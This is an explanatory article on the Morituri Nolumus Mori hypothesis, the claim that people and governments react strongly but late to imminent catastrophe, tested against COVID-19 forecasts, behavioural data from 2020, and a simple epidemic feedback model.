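# The Morituri Nolumus Mori effect: strong but late reactions to catastrophe

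## What the effect is and where the idea comes from

The Morituri Nolumus Mori (MNM) effect is the claimed tendency of people and governments to react strongly, but late and briefly, to an imminent deadly threat. Sammy Martin, who now works on AI governance, coined the name in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. Martin set out the idea in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, an essay posted on 13 June 2020 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, forecasting and the dangers of advanced AI. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects.

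The Morituri Nolumus Mori effect is a hypothesis from one essay, not an established effect. The name rarely appears outside that essay, the replies to it and a few later comments on the same forums. Most of the evidence for or against the hypothesis comes from economists, epidemiologists, psychologists and political scientists who were studying other questions.

The essay grew out of a comment that Martin wrote on 27 February 2020. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, gave a 19 percent chance that the new virus would spread to billions of people. Martin suggested treating the moment as a rehearsal, to learn what it is like to face a real prospect of global disaster within the year. The comment did not class COVID-19 itself as an existential risk, or even as a catastrophic one. By June, Martin thought that governments in Western Europe had prepared badly and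 moved slowly, as many people on the forum had predicted, but that governments and citizens had then done much more than they had predicted.

Much of the argument depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 3, ten cases lead to 30, then 90, then 270. If R is 0.7, a hundred cases lead to 70, then 49, and the outbreak dies away. If R is exactly 1, the number of new cases holds steady. R0 is the value before anyone reacts, which Martin puts at 3 to 4 for the coronavirus of early 2020, and Rt is the value at time t. The difference between R0 and Rt roughly measures how much people's actions have slowed the disease, though growing immunity also lowers Rt. By Martin's figures, European lockdowns brought Rt down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the Wuhan lockdown brought it down to 0.4.

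### The Latin

The name comes from Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy novel *The Last Hero* (2001). A small crew flies a dragon-powered spacecraft to stop a band of elderly barbarians from blowing up the home of the gods, which would destroy the world. Rincewind, a cowardly wizard, proposes the mission's motto, *Morituri Nolumus Mori*. When the city's ruler makes him translate it, he says "We who are about to die don't want to" (quoted in Goodreads' *The Last Hero Quotes*). L-Space's *APF Chapter 3*, a fan guide to Pratchett's allusions, calls the motto dog-Latin and traces it to the Roman gladiators' salute to the emperor, "Morituri te salutant" ("We who are about to die salute you").

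In the name, *nolumus* ("we do not want") governs *mori* ("to die"), so it refers to a reluctance to die, which motivates the strong reaction. Newcomers can easily misread it as a reluctance to act. The other half of the pattern Martin describes is that people fail to act beforehand, but this is not part of the Latin name.

### Four claims in one

Martin defines the effect as a "consistent, short-term aversion to danger" that is stronger than many people suspected, and that most governments and individuals have but cannot sustain once the threat is no longer imminent. That sentence and the essay around it combine four claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

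The reaction is strong in the sense that it is stronger than forecast. Martin grants that hardly anyone would have denied the effect outright and expected people to walk willingly to their deaths, but people disagreed about its size. In early March 2020, some forecasters thought full lockdowns were out of the question in Europe, and European governments then imposed them.

The reaction also comes late. Martin compares the change to a phase transition, like water freezing at a threshold temperature. A population that was indifferent to looming trouble can become alarmed without learning anything new, and respond to warnings it ignored a month earlier. The definition does not specify how late the reaction comes, which matters a great deal for a danger that grows quickly.

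The effect is brief because people become less cautious as the threat recedes. It therefore offers little help against anything that requires years of steady restraint.

Finally, the effect works as a brake, slowing a catastrophe that is already under way. Martin thinks people react more forcefully than expected, but with no more forethought than expected. Stockpiling masks or choosing between strategies takes planning, which contributes separately. Martin attributes the difference between Germany and the United States in 2020 to Germany having done some planning at all, not to its plan being brilliant.

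The human reaction to an epidemic also has limited strength. In Martin's view, the suppression measures of spring 2020 would have worked perfectly against a virus with an R0 of 1.5 to 2, but would clearly have been inadequate against one with an R0 of 8. Suppose, for illustration, that the same caution prevents 70 percent of the infections that would otherwise occur in each case. An R0 of 3.5 then falls to about 1, and the epidemic stalls. An R0 of 1.75 falls to about 0.5, and the epidemic dies out. An R0 of 8 falls only to 2.4, so cases still more than double with each round of infection.

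Martin finds an earlier version of the idea in a pre-pandemic interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill. MacAskill argued that in a country of 300 million, one percentage point of extinction risk means three million expected deaths, so the United States should be willing to pay many trillions of dollars to remove it, even if it cared nothing for foreigners or the future. He thought something would have to go wildly wrong for the main actors to be irrational enough not to act. The resemblance is looser than Martin suggests, because a government that reasoned this way would pay for protection years ahead as readily as in the final month, which the governments in Martin's account don't do.

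### A gap between forecasts and events

Towards the end of the essay, Martin cautions that the effect is defined "in terms of the map, not the territory", meaning in terms of what forecasters believed rather than the world itself. Strictly, Martin claims to have found a regular pattern in forecasters' mistakes, in which they underestimated the short-term reaction but correctly predicted how weak advance planning would be. The pattern may reflect a stable fact about human behaviour, and Martin allows that social psychologists may already have one or more names for it. It may also be a by-product of many local facts about the response to one virus, though Martin considers this implausible.

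The size of this gap depends on whose forecasts are used. In the comments under *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, Stefan Schubert, a researcher in philosophy and psychology, recalls an economist friend saying on 9 March 2020 that most rich countries would not see very high mortality, "but only due to drastic measures". The friend also thought that economists often err in the other direction, because many of their models assume that people take the future fully into account. The gap is small when measured against that friend's forecast. If every forecaster learned from 2020, the gap would close even though nobody's behaviour had changed. The claim therefore has to be about behaviour to be useful for the next danger, and other evidence can test it in that form.

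Martin also admits in the same comments to having made no real prediction, only "a light suggestion" in mid-March that things might go better than expected and an explicit "we were wrong" in April, when much of the evidence had already come in. Martin fitted the hypothesis to the events it explains. That is a normal way for a hypothesis to begin, but it means the first months of COVID-19 cannot also serve as an independent test of it.

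### Sleepwalk bias

Four years earlier, Schubert (2016) had described a related idea in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. He gave the name sleepwalk bias to forecasters' error of underestimating how much people will do to avoid a disaster. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts that resources would run out, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. He argues that most of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked with determination and ingenuity to prevent it.

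Schubert proposes two causes. The first is that extending a trend into the future takes less mental effort than working out how people will respond to it and change it. The second is that people confuse predictions with warnings without noticing. A prediction, in his sense, is what a person would bet on, whereas a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. The confusion makes a sound warning look like a prediction that was too gloomy. Some forecasters may even intend their prophecies to be self-defeating.

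In his comments on Martin's essay, Schubert adds a passage from the social theorist Jon Elster that points to another source of the error. Elster, borrowing from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, writes that we tend to see other people as "younger siblings", less capable of deliberation than we know ourselves to be. As an example, another commenter remembers expecting in early 2020 that the public would carry on much as usual until the hospitals filled up, while planning to sit out the epidemic safely at home. Other people also decided to stay home, though somewhat later.

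Schubert does not think that people always wake up in time. After readers of his post had raised counterexamples, he added five conditions on 24 April 2016 that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen at all, or those who would have to act cannot easily observe it. He cites the financial crisis and, possibly, artificial general intelligence.
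- People can see the danger, but it is not vivid enough, to voters especially, to outweigh more immediate concerns, as with climate change.
- Conflict stands in the way, as before the First World War, or free riding does, where each party leaves others to bear the cost of a protection from which it benefits. Climate change is his example again.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

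The first three concern noticing the danger in time, and the last two concern being able to act on it. Schubert suspects that forecasters pay too little attention to such differences and assume about the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere. If so, they will sometimes be too optimistic, but he claims only that they are too pessimistic more often.

One reader cited as counterexamples the *Titanic*, whose crew had more than two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats and did not fill them, and the summer of 1914, when diplomats had over a month to prevent war. Schubert replied that such cases don't count against sleepwalk bias, since he never denied that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster. Disasters that forecasters wrongly expected people to avert would be evidence against the claim, and enough of them would refute it. The harder problem, raised by another reader, is that nobody has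 a representative sample of predictions and warnings to check. Schubert's list of averted disasters and his critics' list of disasters that happened are both hand-picked, so neither can show how often forecasters err in each direction.

Martin calls sleepwalk bias the mirror image of the MNM effect. The bias is a forecaster's failure to anticipate the behaviour that the MNM effect describes. Schubert's idea is broader, though, because it covers any action that averts a disaster, including work done years ahead. For example, engineers repaired most of the vulnerable computer code before 1 January 2000. A forecaster who expected chaos that night may have suffered from sleepwalk bias, but the repair was planned, so it was not an instance of the MNM effect. Martin's claim covers only the late surge of action, and Martin also holds that pessimists about planning were right.

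### Adams's law of slow-moving disasters

Scott Adams, the creator of *Dilbert*, made a much bolder claim than either. *Review of Scott Adams' "How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big"* recounts a telephone interview in which Adams told the reviewer his "law of slow-moving disasters": "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed". He trusted this law enough to expect that the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, would probably turn out all right.

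A commenter under Schubert's post quoted the examples Adams gave elsewhere: the famine Malthus predicted, nuclear war, running out of oil, and American public debt. Another reader pointed out that the debt had kept growing even as deficits shrank. A third doubted that the Cold War counted as a disaster people saw coming and found a way to avoid, given its close calls and a peaceful end that surprised nearly everyone.

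Schubert distinguished his position from Adams's. Adams makes an all-things-considered claim about how disasters turn out, and a single clear counterexample refutes it. Schubert offers one reason among others for thinking that forecasts are too pessimistic, and he allows that stronger reasons on the other side could mean that we are too optimistic about existential risk overall. Martin differs from Adams in a different way. Adams relies on people having plenty of notice, while Martin thinks they waste most of it and are rescued, if at all, by a rushed effort near the end.

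### What might strengthen or weaken the reaction

If the reaction exists, it cannot be equally strong for every danger. One comment under *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* lists eight factors that may affect its strength, though nobody in the discussion measured them: how fast the danger grows, how certain it is, how intuitive it is, how much people trust one another and agree on the facts, whether they remember a similar disaster, how hard it is to coordinate, how great the danger is, and how tractable the problem seems.

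All of the eight except trust, memory and the size of the danger correspond to Schubert's conditions. Martin suggests that a pandemic may draw an unusually firm response because people have some historical memory of plagues and an evolved disgust that steers them away from infection. They have no comparably old memories or instincts about nuclear war, and have never faced a hostile artificial intelligence, so they might react less strongly to either. Trust matters because people can react to the current level of danger only if they know what it is and believe it. Martin therefore expects high-trust countries to do better, and says that Japan, Denmark and Sweden had done better than their governments' measures alone would suggest, but gives no figures.

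The comment and Schubert appear to disagree about speed. According to the comment, a sudden rise in danger triggers the reaction and a gradual one would not, whereas Schubert says people sleepwalk when a catastrophe comes too fast. Both can be right if some rises are steep enough to frighten people but slow enough to leave them time to act. A deadlier threat gives people more reason to react, but it may also be more than any reaction can contain, as the virus with an R0 of 8 shows.

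## How people and governments behaved in 2020, compared with the forecasts

The gloomiest forecast in Martin's collection came from Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes on LessWrong. On 1 March 2020, in the thread *What will be the big picture implications of the coronavirus*, Dai wrote that the world would probably lose 2.5 to 10 percent of its population, or 190 to 760 million people. Dai assumed, as epidemiologists did at the time, that about half the world would catch the virus. If 10 to 20 percent of them needed a hospital, there would be 380 to 760 million patients, most of whom would probably die because hospitals would very likely be full. Dai (2020), in *Comment on 'What will be the big-picture implications of the coronavirus'*, later admitted to writing in a hurry and not meaning to sound very confident, but still saw a better than even chance of a global death rate above 2.5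 percent.

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2022 that the pandemic had led to about 14.9 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. Excess deaths are deaths beyond the number expected from earlier years, so they include people who died of COVID-19 without being tested and people whom overloaded hospitals could not treat for other illnesses. Even if the true toll were twice as high, Dai's lowest figure would be more than six times too large. Dai's forecast of infections was much more accurate, although the virus took nearly two years, rather than a few months, to reach about half of humanity. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated that about 44 percent of the world's population had caught the virus at least once by November 2021. Dai's largest error was overestimating how many infected people would die.

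Martin knew that early estimates of severity had been too high. The first data suggested that 10 to 20 percent of infected people in every age group would need hospital care, but Imperial College London later estimated 4.4 percent. A comment under *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* that summer gave a figure of 2.3 percent for Britain, based on 131,412 hospital patients and an estimated 5.75 million infections. Martin estimated that if hospitals had been unable to cope at all, about 2 percent of infected people would have died, compared with the 20 percent that the first data implied.

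If half the world had caught the virus and 2 percent of them had died, the toll would have been about 76 million. On these rough numbers, the mistake about severity accounts for 60 to 90 percent of the deaths Dai forecast. The reaction can explain at most the gap between 76 million and the actual toll, and part of that gap is due to vaccines, better treatment and the young populations of many poor countries.

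### Forecasts about the spread and about governments

Martin replies that a mistake about severity cannot explain mistaken forecasts of what governments would do or how quickly the virus would spread. Forecasts of government action are therefore the better test of the hypothesis, and several of them were wrong. Tara Kirk Sell, an American public health researcher, said in a podcast interview that she had had little faith that stay-at-home orders were possible in the United States and was surprised when they seemed to work. The British government's behavioural advisers also expected much less compliance with a strict lockdown than there was.

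The economist Robin Hanson wrote on 19 March that people should not hope for much if their governments copied only a few surface features of China's policy. Martin takes him to mean that most governments would fail to suppress the virus unless they imitated China closely, including by forcibly isolating the sick. Events contradicted this within weeks. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra et al., 2020) estimated that R in eleven European countries fell from an average of about 3.8 at the start of their epidemics to 0.66 by 4 May. By then it was below 1 in all eleven, from 0.44 in Norway to 0.82 in Belgium.

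Events over a full year support Hanson's doubts better than the first wave did. Western countries showed in the first wave that they could suppress the virus, but few kept it suppressed. Most European countries had a second wave in the autumn and winter, and in some it was far worse than the first. Germany, which Martin names among the countries that did better than expected, reported fewer than 10,000 deaths by the end of September 2020 and about 70,000 by the end of February 2021.

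The moderate forecasts held up well. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who followed the pandemic closely, gave a 90 percent chance that fewer than 3 million Americans would die, and later thought the figure should have been nearer 95 percent. The official American count passed one million in May 2022 and eventually reached about 1.2 million. Good Judgment, a company that pools the forecasts of people with unusually good records ("superforecasters"), put the chance of more than 80 million deaths worldwide at 1 percent. Martin reports that the superforecasters and Metaculus consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths, and credits the MNM effect for this. They were right if one counts only the deaths governments have reported, about 7 million, but WHO's estimate of excess deaths was well over 10 million by the end of 2021.

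Some forecasters outside Martin's circle made the mistake that the hypothesis describes. The Fallacy Files (2020) quotes a warning that Ezekiel Emanuel, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave on American television on 27 March. He assumed that the country already had a million cases, doubling every three or four days, and concluded that 100 million Americans would probably have the virus in four weeks. The arithmetic is right, since seven doublings turn one million into 128 million. But the forecast holds only if nobody changes their behaviour for a month, and millions of people had already changed theirs when he spoke. The United States reached one million confirmed cases at the end of April, so for Emanuel to have been right, tests would have had to miss 99 infections for every one they found.

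Emanuel made a prediction, but many of the frightening numbers of that spring came from models of what would happen without new policies. Once governments changed their policies, nobody could check these numbers, a problem that *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* criticises at length. Such a projection is a warning in Schubert's sense, and if people heed it, the outcome doesn't show whether it was accurate.

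Optimists also made mistakes. Econlib's *My Bet on Covid-19 and Why I Might Lose* describes an estimate of 99,000 American deaths, which assumed that 6 percent of the population would catch the virus and 0.5 percent of those people would die. The official count passed that figure before the end of May 2020. Martin's essay, which tries to explain why pessimists were wrong, gives no examples of optimists' mistakes. Some early alarms were also less extreme than Dai's. *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged readers to prepare for a pandemic because it put the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year at above 2 percent. Martin's examples, like Schubert's, are hand-picked, so they cannot show how common the pessimists' mistake was.

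Martin's expectations were partly right. Martin ruled out a single sharp peak, and the pandemic did come in waves. Martin also suggested that the worst case for almost every country was an R of about 1.5, that explosive growth had become very rare, and that badly hit places such as Manhattan had enough immunity to contain the virus even with imperfect measures. But New York had a second wave in the winter of 2020–21, India had an explosive epidemic in the spring of 2021, and the Omicron variant caused one almost everywhere at the end of that year. New variants explain much of this, and Martin could hardly have foreseen them in June 2020. Still, the short-term reaction that Martin called "reliable and predictable" did not prevent explosive growth in these later waves.

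### American shoppers on either side of a border

Phone and bank records measure behaviour more directly than death tolls, which also depend on biology and medicine. In 2020, several groups of economists used these records to separate what people did by choice from what the law made them do, though none set out to test the MNM effect.

Rising infections both frighten people and prompt governments to issue lockdown orders, so it is hard to tell how much of a fall in shopping is due to fear and how much to the orders. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, separated the two effects by comparing businesses in the same local economy but under different rules. For example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just across the border in Iowa, never did. People in the four towns commute to the same places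 and had much the same reasons to be afraid, so a difference in how often they went out should reflect the order.

The data came from about 45 million phones, roughly a tenth of those in the United States, and covered customer visits to 2.25 million businesses between 1 March and 16 May. Visits fell by about 60 percent from the start of March to the low point in mid-April. A simple comparison between places and weeks with and without orders suggests that the orders cut visits by more than half. When Goolsbee and Syverson compared only businesses within the same commuting area, the effect of an order shrank to about 7 percent, because people also stayed away from businesses on the side of the border without an order.

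Other patterns in the data point to fear. Visits had dropped considerably before most of the orders began. ProMarket's *Social Distancing Laws Cause Only Small Losses of Economic Activity* (2020) reports the same timing in credit card records, with spending already dropping in many states before they announced stay-at-home orders. Visits fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, and the busiest shops lost more customers than quiet ones in the same trade. When some states and counties lifted their orders, visits rose by about 5 percent, close to the 8 percent drop when the orders began. Lifting the orders did not bring back the customers who had stayed away out of fear.

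However, not all of the other nine tenths of the fall came from private decisions. By mid-March, American schools, sports leagues and large employers had closed or sent people home, and the federal government had declared a national emergency. These changes affected both sides of a state border, so a comparison across the border cannot measure their effect. An order in Illinois may also have alarmed people in Iowa. The study therefore shows that local stay-at-home orders added little, but not that people would have done the same without any government action.

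Studies of employment find that government policy had a larger effect. *Optimal pandemic control strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions* cites an estimate that state policies caused 60 percent of the 12-point fall in the American employment rate between January and April 2020. Goolsbee and Syverson object that the researchers who made this estimate could not rule out that employment had begun to fall before the policies took effect. The two results also measure different things, since an order to close a restaurant can put its waiters out of work even if most of the customers had already stopped coming.

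### Denmark and Sweden

Neighbouring Denmark and Sweden offered a cleaner comparison. Both epidemics began in the last week of February 2020, and deaths rose at a similar pace until late March. On 11 March the Danish prime minister announced a national lockdown, which closed schools and much of the public sector. A week later the government shut shopping malls, nightclubs and hairdressers and limited restaurants to takeaway. Sweden relied mostly on advice, asking sick people to stay at home and recommending working from home. It let most private businesses operate freely, but banned gatherings of more than 500 people and later of more than 50.

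In *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*, Andersen, Hansen and colleagues (2020) followed the spending of about 860,000 Danske Bank customers in Denmark and Sweden until 5 April. Compared with estimates of what they would have spent in a normal year, Danes cut their spending by almost 29 percent and Swedes by about 25 percent. In the version published in PNAS that August, Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020) give a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 5 percentage points for the difference, which they attribute to the Danish shutdown. By this measure, Swedes made about six sevenths of the Danish adjustment without being ordered to.

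The shutdown had a small average effect on spending, but it affected young and old in opposite ways. It reduced spending by people under 30, who had little to fear from the virus and would otherwise have gone out more. It slightly increased spending by people over 70, probably because the virus was less widespread and they felt safer in shops and on buses. People thus reacted to their own level of danger, as one would expect if they were driven by the wish to avoid death.

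Swedes were acting partly on advice from their public health agency. *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle* describes Denmark's laws and executive orders as "sticks" and Sweden's guidelines and recommendations as "sermons", and reports that it is difficult to say how much either achieved. The comparison is therefore between orders and advice, and does not show how people behave when their government offers neither.

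### What the slower reaction cost Sweden

Spending is a poor guide to infections, and Denmark and Sweden had very different death tolls. Two weeks after the Danish shutdown began, weekly deaths in Sweden climbed to more than 40 percent above normal, while in Denmark they levelled off at about 5 percent above. *Trading Health for Wealth* reports that by late July COVID-19 had killed 561 people per million in Sweden and between 47 and 59 per million in Norway and Finland. Sweden compares much better over the whole pandemic, and its total excess mortality between 2020 and 2022 was low by European standards. But in the first wave, when the reaction was the only protection anyone had, Sweden's was clearly less effective.

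Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021), in *The lockdown effect*, estimated what a lockdown would have done in Sweden. They compared the country with an artificial Sweden, a mixture of countries that had locked down, mainly Denmark, the Netherlands, Finland and Norway, chosen to best match Sweden's early infections, population and age structure. The real Sweden recorded 83,375 new infections between mid-March and September 2020, and the artificial one 20,738. They concluded that a nine-week lockdown would have cut infections by 75 percent and, using a different mixture that matched Sweden's early deaths, that it would have cut deaths by 38 percent. The real and artificial Sweden diverged only after three or four weeks. Born and colleagues think this delay may be due to the Swedes' own caution. Phone data confirm that this caution was substantial, though less than in the countries under lockdown.

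Timing seems to have mattered more than the eventual size of the reaction. In *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19*, Mishra, Scott and colleagues (2021) estimated how R changed from day to day in each country, then applied each country's path to the others. They estimated that Sweden would have had about a fifth as many deaths with Denmark's path, and Denmark three to four times as many with Sweden's. Surveys and phone records show that Swedes changed their behaviour more slowly than their neighbours in March, but had changed it about as much by April. Infections were doubling every three or four days, so a delay of three days could double the number of deaths.

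The exchange covers whole national responses, including both the rules and people's behaviour, so it does not show which of the two Sweden lacked. The result still qualifies the good news in the spending data. Swedes reacted strongly on advice alone, and R fell below 1 in Sweden as it did elsewhere, but thousands of people died because it fell later. *The effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the demand for health care* reports that after the short lockdowns in Denmark and Norway ended, people there took about two months to become as mobile as Swedes, and hospital admissions did not rise significantly.

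### How many deaths the reaction prevented

As another sign of how strong the reaction was, Martin cites an estimate by Flaxman and colleagues that measures in eleven European countries had averted 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020. Their model uses recorded deaths, an assumed fatality rate and the usual delay between infection and death to estimate how many people had caught the virus several weeks earlier. It then calculates R from those infections. To estimate the deaths averted, they ran the model again with R fixed at its starting value, as though nothing had changed, and took the difference between the two death tolls.

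In the main model, R can change only on a day when a government introduces a measure. If people grow steadily more cautious during the week before a lockdown, the model attributes their caution to one of the measures, usually the lockdown. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that R would have fallen to some extent without any intervention, and that their figure for deaths without one is therefore too high. They also mention an assumption that lowers the figure, which is that hospitals would have treated patients equally well however many arrived.

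Later accounts soon left out these cautions. In Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Flaxman says that measures such as lockdown and school closures "have saved about 3.1 million lives". NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) credits lockdown alone with saving the 3.1 million, including 470,000 in the United Kingdom and 690,000 in France. Martin mentions the caution about hospitals, which would make the true number higher, but omits the one about behaviour, which would make it lower, even though his essay is about how strongly people react to danger.

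Critics writing in *Nature* later reran the model's code and concentrated on Sweden, the only one of the eleven countries without a lockdown. R fell below 1 there too, and the model could not attribute the fall to a lockdown. It instead estimated that the Swedish ban on public events had cut transmission by 71 percent, although it found that similar bans had almost no effect in the other ten countries. The critics showed that the model attributed most of the reduction to whichever measure came last in a country. When they changed which Swedish measure counted as the last, the model attributed most of the reduction to that one instead. They accepted that the measures had slowed the virus, but argued that one could not tell from the data how much each had contributed, because governments had introduced them within days of one another. Flaxman and colleagues published a reply. The same group's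 comparison of Britain, Sweden and Denmark a year later avoids the problem by letting R vary freely and not attributing the changes to particular measures.

The criticism matters much more to the question of whether lockdowns work than to the MNM effect, because Martin's claim covers governments and individuals together. R would have stayed at 3.8 until May only if nobody had reacted at all, so the 3.1 million is better read as a rough estimate of the deaths prevented by the whole reaction, both official and voluntary. The estimate is still very uncertain, and some of those deaths were only postponed. It implies that the reaction prevented more than 95 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred by 4 May. Born and colleagues' figure of 38 percent is much smaller mainly because they compared a lockdown with what Swedes actually did, and Swedes had already reacted.

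### Could something else have slowed the virus?

Too few people had caught the virus by the spring of 2020 for immunity, rather than changed behaviour, to explain the fall in R. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that only 3.2 to 4 percent of people in the eleven countries had been infected by 4 May, and that about 70 percent would need to be immune to stop an epidemic with an R0 of 3.8. Their estimate of infections depends on the fatality rate they assumed, but a large antibody survey in Spain gave a very similar result for that country.

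Warmer weather is a more plausible explanation, and it probably made the reaction look more effective in June, when Martin was writing, than it really was. Respiratory viruses generally spread less in summer, and the return of COVID-19 to Europe in the autumn suggests that it does too. But R fell by about four fifths within a few weeks in March, too quickly for the weather to be the main cause. The weather also cannot explain why deaths levelled off in Denmark while they kept rising in Sweden.

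Better treatment lowered the final death toll, which explains part of the gap between Dai's forecast and the outcome, but it came too late to affect the first wave. Researchers running a British trial announced on 16 June 2020 that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Such treatments did not affect how many people caught the virus in March or how many stayed at home.

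None of these rival explanations accounts for the sudden fall in R. But the hospitalisation rate explains most of the error in the worst forecasts of deaths, and Martin gives it too little weight. Someone who had correctly predicted the public's reaction on 1 March but believed the early hospital data would still have expected far too many deaths.

### Vaccines

Martin describes the effect as a brake that can slow a disaster but does not repair anything. Vaccines did more than slow the pandemic. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna gave its first volunteer an experimental vaccine on 16 March. In November, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine had worked in a large trial, and Britain approved it on 2 December. The previous record for developing a vaccine, set with mumps in the 1960s, was about four years.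 Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines had prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use.

This was partly a crisis response on a huge scale. The United States government paid companies to manufacture hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, a gamble it would hardly have taken in a normal year. The government was also planning many months ahead, which is more foresight than one would expect from Martin's account of governments under threat. Two months after the essay, Martin noted in a comment that news about vaccines was better than expected.

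Yet the speed depended on work done before the emergency. Researchers had spent decades learning how to use messenger RNA, which both of these vaccines rely on, and had studied the surface protein of related coronaviruses after the outbreaks of SARS and MERS. Specialists also began work on the vaccines in January, two months before most Western governments took strong action, so this was not a late reaction in Martin's sense. The public's caution then gave them time, because everyone who avoided infection until 2021 could have some protection before encountering the virus. Delaying harm is much more useful when somebody is already working on a solution, and for COVID-19 a solution was unusually close.

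### What one pandemic can establish

People and governments reacted very strongly in spring 2020. Americans made 60 percent fewer visits to businesses. Scandinavians cut their spending about four times as much as people typically do when they lose their jobs, and the French and Spanish, who had worse outbreaks and stricter rules, cut theirs about twice as much as the Scandinavians. European countries reduced transmission by an average of 82 percent. A cut of that size would stop any virus with an R0 below about 5.6, but Martin's hypothetical virus with an R0 of 8 would still have an R of 1.4 and keep spreading. These figures come from a peak that lasted for weeks, so they are weak evidence of what people could sustain for a year.

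The evidence is weaker on why the reaction was so strong. In a Chicago Booth article, Syverson points out that people take precautions only until the trouble outweighs the reduction in their own risk. Anyone could decide alone to stay at home, and doing so protected them. Few other catastrophes give people such a direct way to protect themselves.

The thirteen European lockdowns listed by Born and colleagues are much weaker evidence about how governments react to danger than thirteen independent decisions would be. All of them began between 9 and 28 March 2020, from 13 to 24 days after infections had passed one per million inhabitants. The governments faced the same virus and had watched the same reports from hospitals in northern Italy. Each new lockdown also made the next one easier to justify, and made it harder for other governments to explain why they had not followed.

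## How danger and caution regulate each other, and when the reaction comes too late

After the first wave, the American epidemic neither surged again nor died out. The blogger Scott Alexander noticed that R in the United States had stayed oddly close to 1 for a month or two. He suggested a reason, which Martin quotes in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*: when cases fall, people stop worrying and go out, and when cases rise, they get scared and stay home. This would keep the number of new cases roughly steady.

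Martin adopted this idea. R could have settled anywhere between 0 and 4, and it seemed too neat a coincidence that it settled almost exactly at 1, where cases neither grow nor shrink. In Martin's view, fear pushes R down whenever the danger mounts, and the usual lack of foresight lets R rise again when the danger recedes. This feedback loop works like a thermostat, which heats a room when it is cold and stops when it is warm.

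Economists had already described such a loop in the AIDS epidemic, although Martin wondered whether 2020 was the first time one had slowed a widespread disaster, since earlier populations had no daily figures to react to. Atkeson (2021), in *Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics*, credits Tomas Philipson with pioneering this work. Philipson argued that the demand for protection is "prevalence-elastic", meaning that it rises and falls with the share of people who have the disease. People are more willing to give up money, effort or pleasure to avoid infection when the risk is high.

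Private precautions therefore have a limited effect, because people drop them once they have worked, and the disease comes back. Public measures also achieve less than one would expect, because people take fewer precautions of their own when they see fewer infections around them. Andrew Atkeson, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks that governments behave much as individuals do. American states tightened their rules when infections and hospital admissions rose and loosened them when they fell. He compares the loop to cruise control, which keeps a car's speed within a narrow range uphill and downhill.

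### A simple model

The standard models of epidemics leave this loop out. In these models, people meet one another at the same rate however many of them are dying, so the disease slows only when it runs short of people to infect. The simplest way to add caution is to let R fall as deaths rise:

R(d) = R0 × exp(−κd)

Here d is the number of deaths per million people per day, and κ (kappa) is the strength of the reaction. The factor exp(−κd) equals 1 when nobody is dying and shrinks towards 0 as deaths rise. If κ is 0.2, an illustrative value, each additional daily death per million reduces transmission by about 18 percent.

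Suppose that R0 is 3. With no deaths, R is 3 and the disease spreads freely. At 2 deaths per million a day, R is about 2, and at 10 it is about 0.4. Somewhere in between, R is exactly 1 and deaths hold steady. To find this resting point, called d*, set R(d) equal to 1. Then exp(−κd*) = 1/R0, and taking logarithms gives

d* = ln(R0)/κ

With κ at 0.2, the resting point is about 2.0 daily deaths per million people for an R0 of 1.5, 5.5 for an R0 of 3, and 10.4 for an R0 of 8. In a country the size of the United States, these rates would mean roughly 670, 1,800 and 3,400 deaths a day. If deaths drop below the resting point, people relax, R rises above 1 and deaths climb again, while if deaths exceed it, people grow more cautious and deaths fall.

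The formula simplifies the one in Atkeson's *Online Appendix for “Behavior and the Dynamics of Epidemics”* (2021). His κ is the sum of three reactions to deaths: people choosing to go out less, rules such as closures that make them go out less, and measures such as masks that make each outing safer. He doesn't try to separate public from private reactions, which suits the MNM effect because it also covers both.

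R settles at 1 in this model whether the reaction is strong or weak. Halving κ from 0.2 to 0.1 would not change that, but twice as many people would die each day. An R near 1 is therefore a sign that people react to danger, but it doesn't measure how strongly. The strength shows in how many deaths people tolerated before they changed their behaviour enough to stop the rise.

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, used a different formula that let them vary how abruptly people react. In one of their main examples, transmission halves when deaths reach 5 per million people a day. If the reaction is gradual, transmission falls by a third at half that death rate and by two thirds at double the rate. With the most abrupt reaction they tried, which resembles Martin's phase transition, transmission falls by only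 6 percent at half the rate but by 94 percent at double.

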